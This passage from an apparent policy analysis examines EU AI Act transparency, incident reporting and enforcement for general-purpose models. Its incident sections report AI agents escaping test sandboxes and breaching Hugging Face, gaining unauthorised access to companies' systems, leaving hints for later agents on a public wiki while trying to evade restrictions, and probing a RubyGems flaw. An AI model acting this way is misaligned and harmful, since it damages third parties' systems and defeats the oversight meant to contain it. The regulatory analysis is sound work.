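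Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, all signatories, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Among the categories the study singled out, documentation of deceptive behaviour lost the most points. The benchmark combined Stanford's index with the AI Act's documentation list for high-risk AI systems, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of a Model Report is public. The exercise cost less than $3 in total, and scoring that cheap can probably detect whether a topic appears but not whether the account of it is accurate. Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 smaller ones, which shows how hard it is to compare companies without a common format.

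In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision would tell a reader about it. For 64% of these changes, the account left out the change or its direction, and for 30% it did not even mention the type of commitment that had changed. About three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more often silent about weakening (70%) than about strengthening (52%).

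These figures have limitations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stronger in another respect, which raises the three-quarters figure. A Claude model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked the coding. The sample also includes companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

Anthropic published marked-up versions showing every change to its voluntary policy from version 2.2 onwards, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. However, Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers cannot check its published list of changes against them. The Code requires a changelog with every Framework update sent to the AI Office, but Measure 10.2 does not expressly require signatories to include it in the public version.

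### Publication by default

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on data policy, wants future rules to require public documentation. It argues that researchers, journalists and civil society organisations need this information to evaluate AI. It also argues that vague text boxes encourage "transparency washing", in which a company appears open without becoming more accountable. Among other things, it proposes more specific questions and machine-readable answers, which would make companies easier to compare.

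ODI's criticism concerns the Code's transparency chapter, which only encourages signatories to consider publishing their model documentation. That documentation covers things like data and training, where secrecy protects commercial interests more than public safety. The case for publishing full Model Reports is weaker, because a complete account of how safeguards fail would help people who want to defeat them, and companies might write less candidly if the reports were public.

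These objections justify removing passages, but not withholding everything. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers a similar problem for models that companies use only internally, and argues that high-level disclosures, redacted reports or secure audits can probably deal with the main difficulties. Measure 10.2 already allows removals to protect safeguards and commercial secrets. Its drafters could have kept those protections and dropped the words "if and insofar as necessary".

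A shortened report is useful only if it agrees with the full one. The AI Office can check this because it has the full report and can read the public summary. But Measure 10.2 does not require signatories to send their summaries to the office, and it has no procedure for comparing the two documents or telling the public about discrepancies. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, but Article 55 does not mention publication, so a missing or misleading summary might not be grounds for a fine. The office could more easily take such failures into account when deciding other matters, such as whether a signatory is acting in good faith and may deliver its next Model Report late.

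## Lists, guidance and studies that the Commission publishes

Companies largely decide what their public summaries contain, but the Commission itself must publish a list of models with systemic risk under Article 52(6). It also issues guidelines, templates and studies to help companies apply the rules. The AI Office has been reading confidential material from providers since August 2025, so some of its publications could draw on that material.

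### The list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to keep the list up to date but sets no deadline. It does not specify what an entry must contain, so a list of model names alone would probably satisfy it.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list by December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect, or to have explained why. Its long list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) covers how a model enters the class, when its provider must notify the Commission and how the provider can contest the classification, but does not mention a public list. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission published the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling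 AI-generated content, but the article mentions no list of models. The Commission's list of the Code's signatories names companies and not their models. A list of models may exist on some obscure page, but it would be of little use to the public there.

Secrecy could justify leaving some models off the list. A notification can be due before training has finished, so an entry might reveal a model that its provider has not announced. The Commission could avoid this by listing the model only after its release. An entry without a compute figure would then reveal little more than that the model falls into the class, which is hard to describe as a trade secret.

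The criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk are also unsettled. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), by Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex, reports that the Commission had given the rules on these criteria low priority that year, according to an internal Commission document. The criteria matter for models that the Commission designates on its own judgement, but they don't prevent it from listing models that qualify through the compute threshold.

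The threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Officials may be reluctant to publish a long list that they would have to shorten later. That worry is understandable, but the Act requires the Commission to keep the list current and lets providers of designated models ask for a reassessment after six months, so legislators must have expected some entries to be removed.

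It can also be hard in practice to decide what counts as one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, all versions a provider develops from the same large pre-training run are the same model, even if the provider sells them under different names. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training.) The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that non-public technical details may be needed to tell whether a release is a new model.

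This already causes confusion. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found that OpenAI had published a summary of training content for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they could not tell why. They reasoned that OpenAI might not need a separate summary if Luna is the base model for Sol, but otherwise might be in breach of the Act.

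A list that grouped releases by the model they came from would settle such cases. It could also clarify when the duties begin. The Commission accepts that a new release may still fall under the transition period for models from before August 2025 if it comes from an older pre-training run. Outsiders who find no safety summary for a new product therefore cannot be sure that its provider has to publish one.

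The list would also reveal some of the Commission's decisions. If a well-known model above the threshold were missing from an otherwise complete list, readers could suspect that the Commission had accepted its provider's argument for an exception.

### Publications that predate the duties

The Commission could not have used Model Reports or notifications under the AI Act in anything it finished before August 2025, when providers' duties began, although officials may have learned things from informal conversations with companies.

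In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the scope of providers' duties. They cover the compute thresholds, how to estimate compute, when a model counts as being on the market, and which duties do not apply to open-source models. The annex gives two methods for estimating compute, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware. Providers must also count the compute they used to generate synthetic training data if that data is not publicly accessible.

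Another part of the guidelines treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It says in its FAQ that few modifications may currently meet this test, but it gives no figures. The guidelines draw on a public consultation and work by outside experts, not on reports from providers.

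The assessment of the Code's adequacy followed by early August 2025 and covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It considered whether the commitments match the law, but could not include evidence of how well companies keep them because no company had yet had time to carry them out.

A later assessment could be quite different. The Commission says it will regularly evaluate whether the Code achieves its objectives and consider facilitating formal updates at least every two years, which would put the first update around the summer of 2027. The Commission would find it hard to evaluate the Code without using signatories' reports, so the evaluation is probably its best opportunity to publish general conclusions from them.

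The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, released six external studies on 14 October 2025. They cover:

- training compute thresholds
- how to decide whether a model is general-purpose
- when a modified model should count as a new one
- how to identify high-impact capabilities
- the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk
- a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk

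The experts worked on these questions between September 2024 and June 2025, before companies had to submit anything, so the later release date is misleading. Their work informed the July guidelines.

The study on modified models uses changes in behaviour to distinguish new models from old ones, while the guidelines use pre-training runs and compute. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, at least roughly, but they usually cannot find out which pre-training run it came from, so under the guidelines the public depends on the Commission or the company to say which products are the same model. The Commission argues that its approach provides legal certainty, since a good boundary between versions is currently hard to define.

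### Publications since August 2025

The AI Office planned to continue its technical compliance dialogues with providers after enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Staff who write guidance could use what they learn in these dialogues without citing them.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. Its fields match the information that signatories promise to provide under Commitment 9 of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The public can see from the template what kind of information the AI Office wants about an incident, but not whether any company has filled it in.

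The Commission's FAQ on general-purpose models reached a wider audience in mid-2026, when The EU AI Act Newsletter reported on it. The Commission compiled the FAQ from questions asked at its webinars and from stakeholders' submissions. Providers may well have asked some of the questions, but asking how a rule works is different from reporting on a model's risks.

The Signatory Taskforce is closer to the confidential material. Signatories set it up to help them apply the Code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it. In March 2026 the taskforce discussed aggregate forecasts and harmful manipulation. Aggregate forecasts matter because the Code lets companies use estimates they produce with other providers to predict when their models will reach a higher risk tier.

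The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered two safety topics, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office presented ways to analyse how people use a model after release, to supplement tests before release. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, the parts of a company's Framework that address whether it may advance its own capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The Office held that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

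The people in these meetings represent the companies that file the reports, and the Office holds those companies' unredacted Frameworks, so the discussion probably drew on some of that information. But CADE's account does not name the companies that have marginal-risk clauses or describe what the clauses permit.

On 21 October 2026 the AI Office published a report on a workshop about outside evaluators, the organisations that test models independently of their developers. According to the European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal on 15 July to experts from 19 organisations. The Office is developing a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In the report, the Office responds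 to participants' concerns and suggested clarifications with its current views, which may change as the field develops.

The European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) a week later. It concerns Commitment 8 of the Code, mainly Measure 8.1, which requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report contains a legal interpretation of the text, a comparison with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and a checklist for companies.

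The AI Office already held relevant evidence on this subject, since every Framework must describe who is responsible for which risk. Comparing those descriptions would have shown how AI companies divide the work in practice. The Commission's description of the report's method mentions no such comparison. The confidentiality rules may have discouraged it, or the report may have been meant only to answer a legal question.

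The table applies the same test to each publication: does it contain confidential submissions from providers, or visibly rest on them?

| Publication | Date | Basis that the Commission or others describe | Confidential submissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models with systemic risk | Apparently unpublished | Notifications and the Commission's own designations | It would have to rest on them in part |
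| Guidelines on providers' duties | July 2025 | Public consultation and expert work | No, the duties had not begun |
| Assessment of the Code's adequacy | By early August 2025 | Comparison of the Code with Articles 53 and 55 | No, the duties had barely begun |
| Six Joint Research Centre studies | 14 October 2025 | Expert work from September 2024 to June 2025 | No, the work predates the duties |
| Template for incident reports | 4 November 2025 | Commitment 9 of the Code | None visible; it is a blank form |
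| FAQ on general-purpose models | By mid-2026 | Webinar questions and stakeholders' submissions | None visible |
| Accounts of taskforce meetings | March and July 2026 | Discussions between signatories and the AI Office | None visible, though some influence is likely |
| Workshop report on outside evaluators | 21 October 2026 | The Office's proposal and experts' comments | None visible |
| Report on risk responsibilities | 28 October 2026 | Legal analysis and practice in other industries | None visible |

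"None visible" means that a reader cannot trace any statement in the publication back to a provider's report. Officials may still have taken into account what they had read. Only the list would have to draw on submissions, and the Commission does not appear to have published it.

### How guidance feeds back into risk assessments

Under Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories include what the AI Office releases in their own risk assessments. Companies can act on this information without knowing where the Office got it.

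The measure applies at the start of an assessment, when a signatory works out which systemic risks its model could pose. The signatory must always include certain risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control. To identify others, it lists candidates, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic risks stemming from its model.

In compiling that list, it must take account of relevant information that it receives "directly or via public releases" from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study advanced AI.

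Suppose three companies' confidential Model Reports each described a model that had learned to hide its mistakes from users. The AI Office could publish a general warning without naming the companies, and every signatory would have to consider the problem in its next risk identification. The Office could then judge from the next Model Reports whether signatories had taken the warning seriously.

The duty is fairly weak. A signatory must take the information into account, but it may conclude that the risk doesn't apply to its model. Measure 2.1 concerns identifying risks, so it doesn't obviously cover advice about who should test a model or which executive should be responsible for it.

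Such advice can also matter because of recital (i), in which signatories recognise that the safety chapter should be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The July 2025 guidelines clearly count as guidance, but it is less clear whether a workshop report of "current views" or a study with a checklist does. A company that ignored either could argue that it was not guidance in this sense, though it would be unwise to rely on that argument with its supervisor.

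News about other companies can have a stronger effect. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses that involve "similar models" and suggest that the signatory's own risks may be unacceptable. If the AI Office published even a short, anonymous account of a near miss, several companies that would not otherwise have heard of it could have a reason to reassess their Frameworks.

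However, the words "directly or via public releases" allow the Office to do all this privately. It could send the same warning to every signatory without publishing anything, and Measure 2.1 would work just as well. A private warning could contain more detail, but the recipients would be competitors of the company that supplied the information, and Article 78 protects that company's secrets from them too.

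Publishing the Office's advice has two advantages over sending it privately. It reaches companies that have not signed the Code and so have no commitment under Measure 2.1, and it lets outside researchers check whether the advice is sound. These advantages do not oblige the Office to publish.

### What guidance reveals about problems the Office has seen

Regulators often write guidance because companies have misunderstood a rule or done something badly, so the subjects of the Commission's publications might be clues to what its confidential files contain.

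The July 2026 meetings seem to support this approach. The AI Office discussed outside evaluators on 15 July and monitoring after release on 17 July. Formal requests for information followed on 29 August. The requests about safety covered both subjects, along with security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The subjects of the Office's public work can thus indicate its enforcement priorities.

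They are much weaker evidence that it has found a problem. The Office may have chosen outside evaluation as the workshop's topic because companies' reports were poor, because the Code is vague on the point, or because everyone in the field was discussing it. If the Office would probably have held the workshop anyway, readers learn little from the fact that it did. Suppose the chance of a workshop was 80% if the Office had seen bad evaluations and 60% if it had not. A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should then raise the probability of bad evaluations only from 50% to about 57%. These figures are invented, but the real ones may not justify a much larger increase.

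The report on risk responsibilities presents the same problem. The Commission says it focuses on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is greatest there. This could mean that companies' Frameworks were unclear about who is responsible for what. It could equally mean that the wording of Measure 8.1 is difficult, which a lawyer could have noticed without seeing a Framework.

The Office could have raised the subject of marginal-risk clauses after reading only public documents. The clauses appear in documents that it receives unredacted, but some companies also publish theirs. In April 2025, OpenAI put one in its Preparedness Framework, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

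The Commission says that if there were an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, it would consider rapid guidance on the AI Act or a rapid update to the Code, in addition to enforcement. Either would be much stronger evidence of a problem than its usual publications, because the Commission would have little reason to issue emergency guidance unless it believed that something was seriously wrong. Even then, readers might not learn whether that belief came from a company's report, a test by the Office or a newspaper.

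The absence of guidance also does not show that companies have no serious problems. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions, and it holds them with providers in private. If many companies share a weakness, the Office may hold a workshop or publish a checklist for all of them. If only one company has a serious problem, the Office is more likely to contact that company directly and may publish no guidance.

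## Serious-incident reports and what became known of them in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that several companies' AI models had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems, and journalists asked the Commission what it had known. Its answers are the main public evidence of how incident reporting under the AI Act works in practice.

### What a provider must report

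Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty covers companies that have not signed the Code, but its only deadline is "without undue delay". Signatories accept a more detailed version in Commitment 9 of the Code, which lists nine items:

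1. when the incident began and ended, as far as the company knows
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the available material that shows how the model was involved
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
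9. related patterns from monitoring the model after release, such as data on near misses

The first report has to cover items 1 to 7. Its deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model led | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
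| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. Article 73 of the Act sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, so the five-day deadline for cybersecurity incidents comes from the Code.

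While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company therefore largely decides when the 60 days begin.

Signatories must also look for incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources they must monitor, and notes that they must give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they keep the resulting records for at least five years, half as long as their technical documentation.

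The AI Office will eventually receive incident reports through another channel. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds a high-risk AI system on its own general-purpose model, it will report serious incidents with that system to the Office instead of national authorities. The amended Act postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so nearly all the reports discussed here fall under Article 55.

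### No duty to publish or acknowledge

Article 55(1)(c) does not require the AI Office to publish a serious-incident report, summarise it or confirm receiving it. Commitment 9 could not add such a duty, because the Code binds its signatories, not the Office. Neither text requires a company to notify an organisation harmed by its model.

Article 73 goes slightly further for high-risk systems by requiring authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, but it does not require them to publish anything either.

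An incident could still become public if it led a signatory to update its Model Report and publish a summary of the update, but Measure 10.2 of the Code does not require these summaries to mention incidents.

Article 78 leaves open whether the existence of a serious-incident report is confidential. In 2026, Commission spokespeople confirmed on the record that a named company had filed one, so the Commission evidently does not regard a report's existence as confidential, at least when the incident is already public.

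### Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

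The next day, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally. They gave no dates and did not say whether the briefings were formal reports under Article 55. They had some reason to present the early contacts favourably, because they were promoting the new rules and the Commission's powers to fine providers began two days later.

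Their account is plausible, though. Even if OpenAI had recognised its own models from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, a report sent before its own announcement on 21 July would have met the Code's five-day deadline. Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act.

### The German wiki

The next incident became widely known through four outside researchers. They found that between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

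When asked about the case on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was fully aware of the incident, had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He declined to say when the report had arrived.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), whose author works for a training company, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. If the incident was serious in the legal sense, OpenAI would have had at most 15 days to file a first report. Outsiders cannot check whether it met the deadline without knowing when it filed. The filing date is hardly a trade secret, but the Commission might have a good reason to withhold it if a late report could become evidence against the company.

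Hennis also points out that the Commission did not name the provision under which OpenAI had filed. A report under Article 55(1)(c) would imply that OpenAI considered the incident serious or was reporting as a precaution, while a voluntary report would imply much less.

### RubyGems

On 11 September, other independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

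A Commission spokesman said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. He did not say that a report had been due. The article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported, although the headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules.

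Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, which conflicts with the accounts of Regnier's statement eleven days earlier. He may have meant the report on Hugging Face, since ABC Color's quotation mentions "an incident report" without saying which incident. Or OpenAI may have reported the wiki incident late, and Euractiv may have relied on older information. Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, so he probably meant a report on it, but the public record does not settle the matter. The Commission could have settled it with a one-line notice giving the date and subject of each report.

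### October to December

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had lost control of agents. The article does not say whether Google DeepMind or Meta had reported anything to the AI Office.

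Virkkunen gave the fullest account of the reporting system a month later, when she spoke to four journalists in Lisbon. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. But the reports did not give the Commission an overall view, and it had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The AI Office had therefore asked both companies on 6 November how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

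The Commission could lack an overall view even if both companies had followed the Code exactly. A signatory that first reported an incident on 21 July and had not resolved it would have had to send three updates by the time Virkkunen spoke. But Commitment 9 covers each incident separately and does not require a company to total its incidents or to list those it considered too minor to report.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

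### Who told the public what

The Commission was not the first to reveal any of the four incidents for which detailed accounts exist.

| Incident | Main public source | What the company said | What the Commission said about reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI's models escaped a test | OpenAI told it before going public |
| Access to three companies' systems | Anthropic | Claude models gained access during tests | Anthropic told it before going public |
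| German wiki, May to July | Four outside researchers | Reportedly said nothing publicly for weeks | It had received an OpenAI report; date withheld, and Euractiv says the wiki went unreported |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | OpenAI could not confirm attempts to exploit a flaw | It had received no formal report |

The companies gave the most detail about how their tests had gone wrong, but they chose what to include. After OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. That became less true over the following weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation of the attack in August, and the researchers who studied the wiki could count edits because the agents had worked on a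 public site.

Outside investigators are much less likely to find an incident that leaves no public trace. If an agent broke into a company's private network, the victim might be the only one outside the model's provider able to detect it. The victim might also not know whose model was behind the attack, as happened to Hugging Face. The AI Office could help most in such cases, because the provider has to tell it which model was involved.

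The Commission mainly added information about its own files, including that there was no formal report on RubyGems. Only the Commission or OpenAI could have disclosed this, and OpenAI had little reason to. The Commission did so in response to journalists, and its statements are scattered across news reports in several languages. It does not appear to have published a summary of any incident report.

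Some public bodies do publish information about incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, explains why the attack counts as an incident, though AI generated the summary. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its test runs. Publishing was easier for the institute than for the AI Office because the institute was describing its own tests.

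### Which events are serious

The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49) by the harm that an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly causes. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition, the harms are:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

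The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry.

The harms listed in Article 3(49) of the Act do not include cyberattacks. The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a type of incident with its own deadline, but under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the same term. A signatory could therefore argue that it has to report a hack only if the hack caused one of the listed harms. The counterargument is that the Code's drafters would not have set a deadline for cyberattacks if most of them fell outside the duty, and that the cost of repairing a compromised system can be serious harm to property. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first is stronger for a company that has not signed the Code, because only the Act binds it.

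Hennis argues that the wiki does not clearly meet the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account showed a breach of fundamental rights. He infers that OpenAI reported more than it had to. His assessment of the harm seems right, but he is assuming that Regnier was referring to the wiki.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems and does not cover the duty in Article 55. It may still help by analogy because both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, but an analogy is a weak basis for deciding whether to fine someone.

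### Incidents during testing

A separate dispute concerns models that cause harm before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how Article 2(8) applies to a model that escapes from a test environment and affects real systems.

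Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the exclusion probably takes the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians for Lawfare (2026), takes the opposite view of that attack but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. An unnamed Commission official told Punto Informatico's source that the Act does not apply during testing, but does if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

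The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission less support than it first appears to. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

Two other arguments are better. The first is that Recital 115 of the Act expects providers to report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so this does not settle the issue. The second is that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released and available in Europe, according to the DIGITAL SME Alliance. An exclusion for activity before release does not cover testing a model that is already on the market, so Herbosch's conclusion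 about this attack seems more convincing than Küsters's.

The same reasoning would not cover an attack in which every model was unreleased. The Commission would then have to rely on the escape itself and its effect in the EU. If an American company's unreleased model hacked only an Australian website, the company might not have to report the hack, even if the same weakness could affect European systems next time.

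### Small incidents and near misses

The definition also applies to each incident separately. Schwab and colleagues, citing a 2026 comparison of EU and Californian rules by Gomez and colleagues, report that neither regime has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. There is no duty to report near misses either. The wiki may illustrate the first gap, since thousands of agents each did something minor and the pattern was more worrying than any single edit.

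The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If OpenAI's agents did try to exploit a flaw in RubyGems and failed, that might count as a near miss. Hennis notes that a near miss can be a reason to update a Model Report, so the AI Office might learn of one that way without receiving an incident report. There was no formal report on RubyGems, but the spokesman said that the Office was already in contact with OpenAI.

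### What silence means

Outsiders could infer more from the absence of a report if the Act set a clear threshold for reporting. For example, if it required a report whenever a model tried to break into someone else's computer system, OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident would mean that it disputed the facts, had not known about them or had broken the rule. Under the present definition, OpenAI could also have accepted the facts and judged in good faith that the harm was not serious. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right from the absence of a report alone.

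They also have trouble working out how a company interprets the threshold. Euractiv inferred from the unreported incidents that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly, while Hennis inferred from the wiki report that it was reading the duty generously. These conclusions, reached within two weeks of each other, differed mainly because Euractiv and Hennis disagreed about what OpenAI had filed.

The Commission's silence is even harder to interpret. It has confirmed or denied reports when journalists asked about particular events, but it has not promised to announce every report it receives. Nobody has mentioned a report from Mistral or Amazon, for instance, but that is very weak evidence that neither has filed one. A company that reports diligently could look worse than one that reports nothing if only the first company's incidents become known.

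The Commission could reduce this uncertainty without disclosing any company's secrets by publishing how it interprets "serious" for models, including whether cyberattacks and escapes from testing count. The AI Office does not seem to have taken the absence of reports as proof that nothing had happened, since in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

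## Information requests, model evaluations and enforcement decisions

The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, an early step in a procedure that can end with a fine or a model's withdrawal from the EU market. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out this procedure but do not require the Commission to publish anything, so the public learns only what officials, companies or journalists decide to reveal.

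### From a question to a fine

The procedure normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page), the Commission may demand the documentation that providers must draw up and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own tasks. The Commission does not have to tell anyone but the recipient about the request, and Article 91 does not stop the recipient from making it public.

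The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office may use its formal powers where informal compliance dialogues are not sufficient. If a provider fixes a problem during either kind of dialogue, there may be no formal document to publish.

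The AI Office can also test the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can do this to check compliance, but only if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It can also test the model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, without requesting information first. It must consult the AI Board in both cases, so the member states will know about a planned test. Article 92 does not require the Office to announce the test or publish the results, nor does it expressly require the Office to give the results to the provider.

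The Commission can then request measures under Article 93 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 93* page). It can ask a provider to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54 on the EU representatives of foreign providers. It can also ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Users would notice a recall but probably not a request to add a safeguard.

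During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Outsiders would not know what the provider had promised unless someone published the decision.

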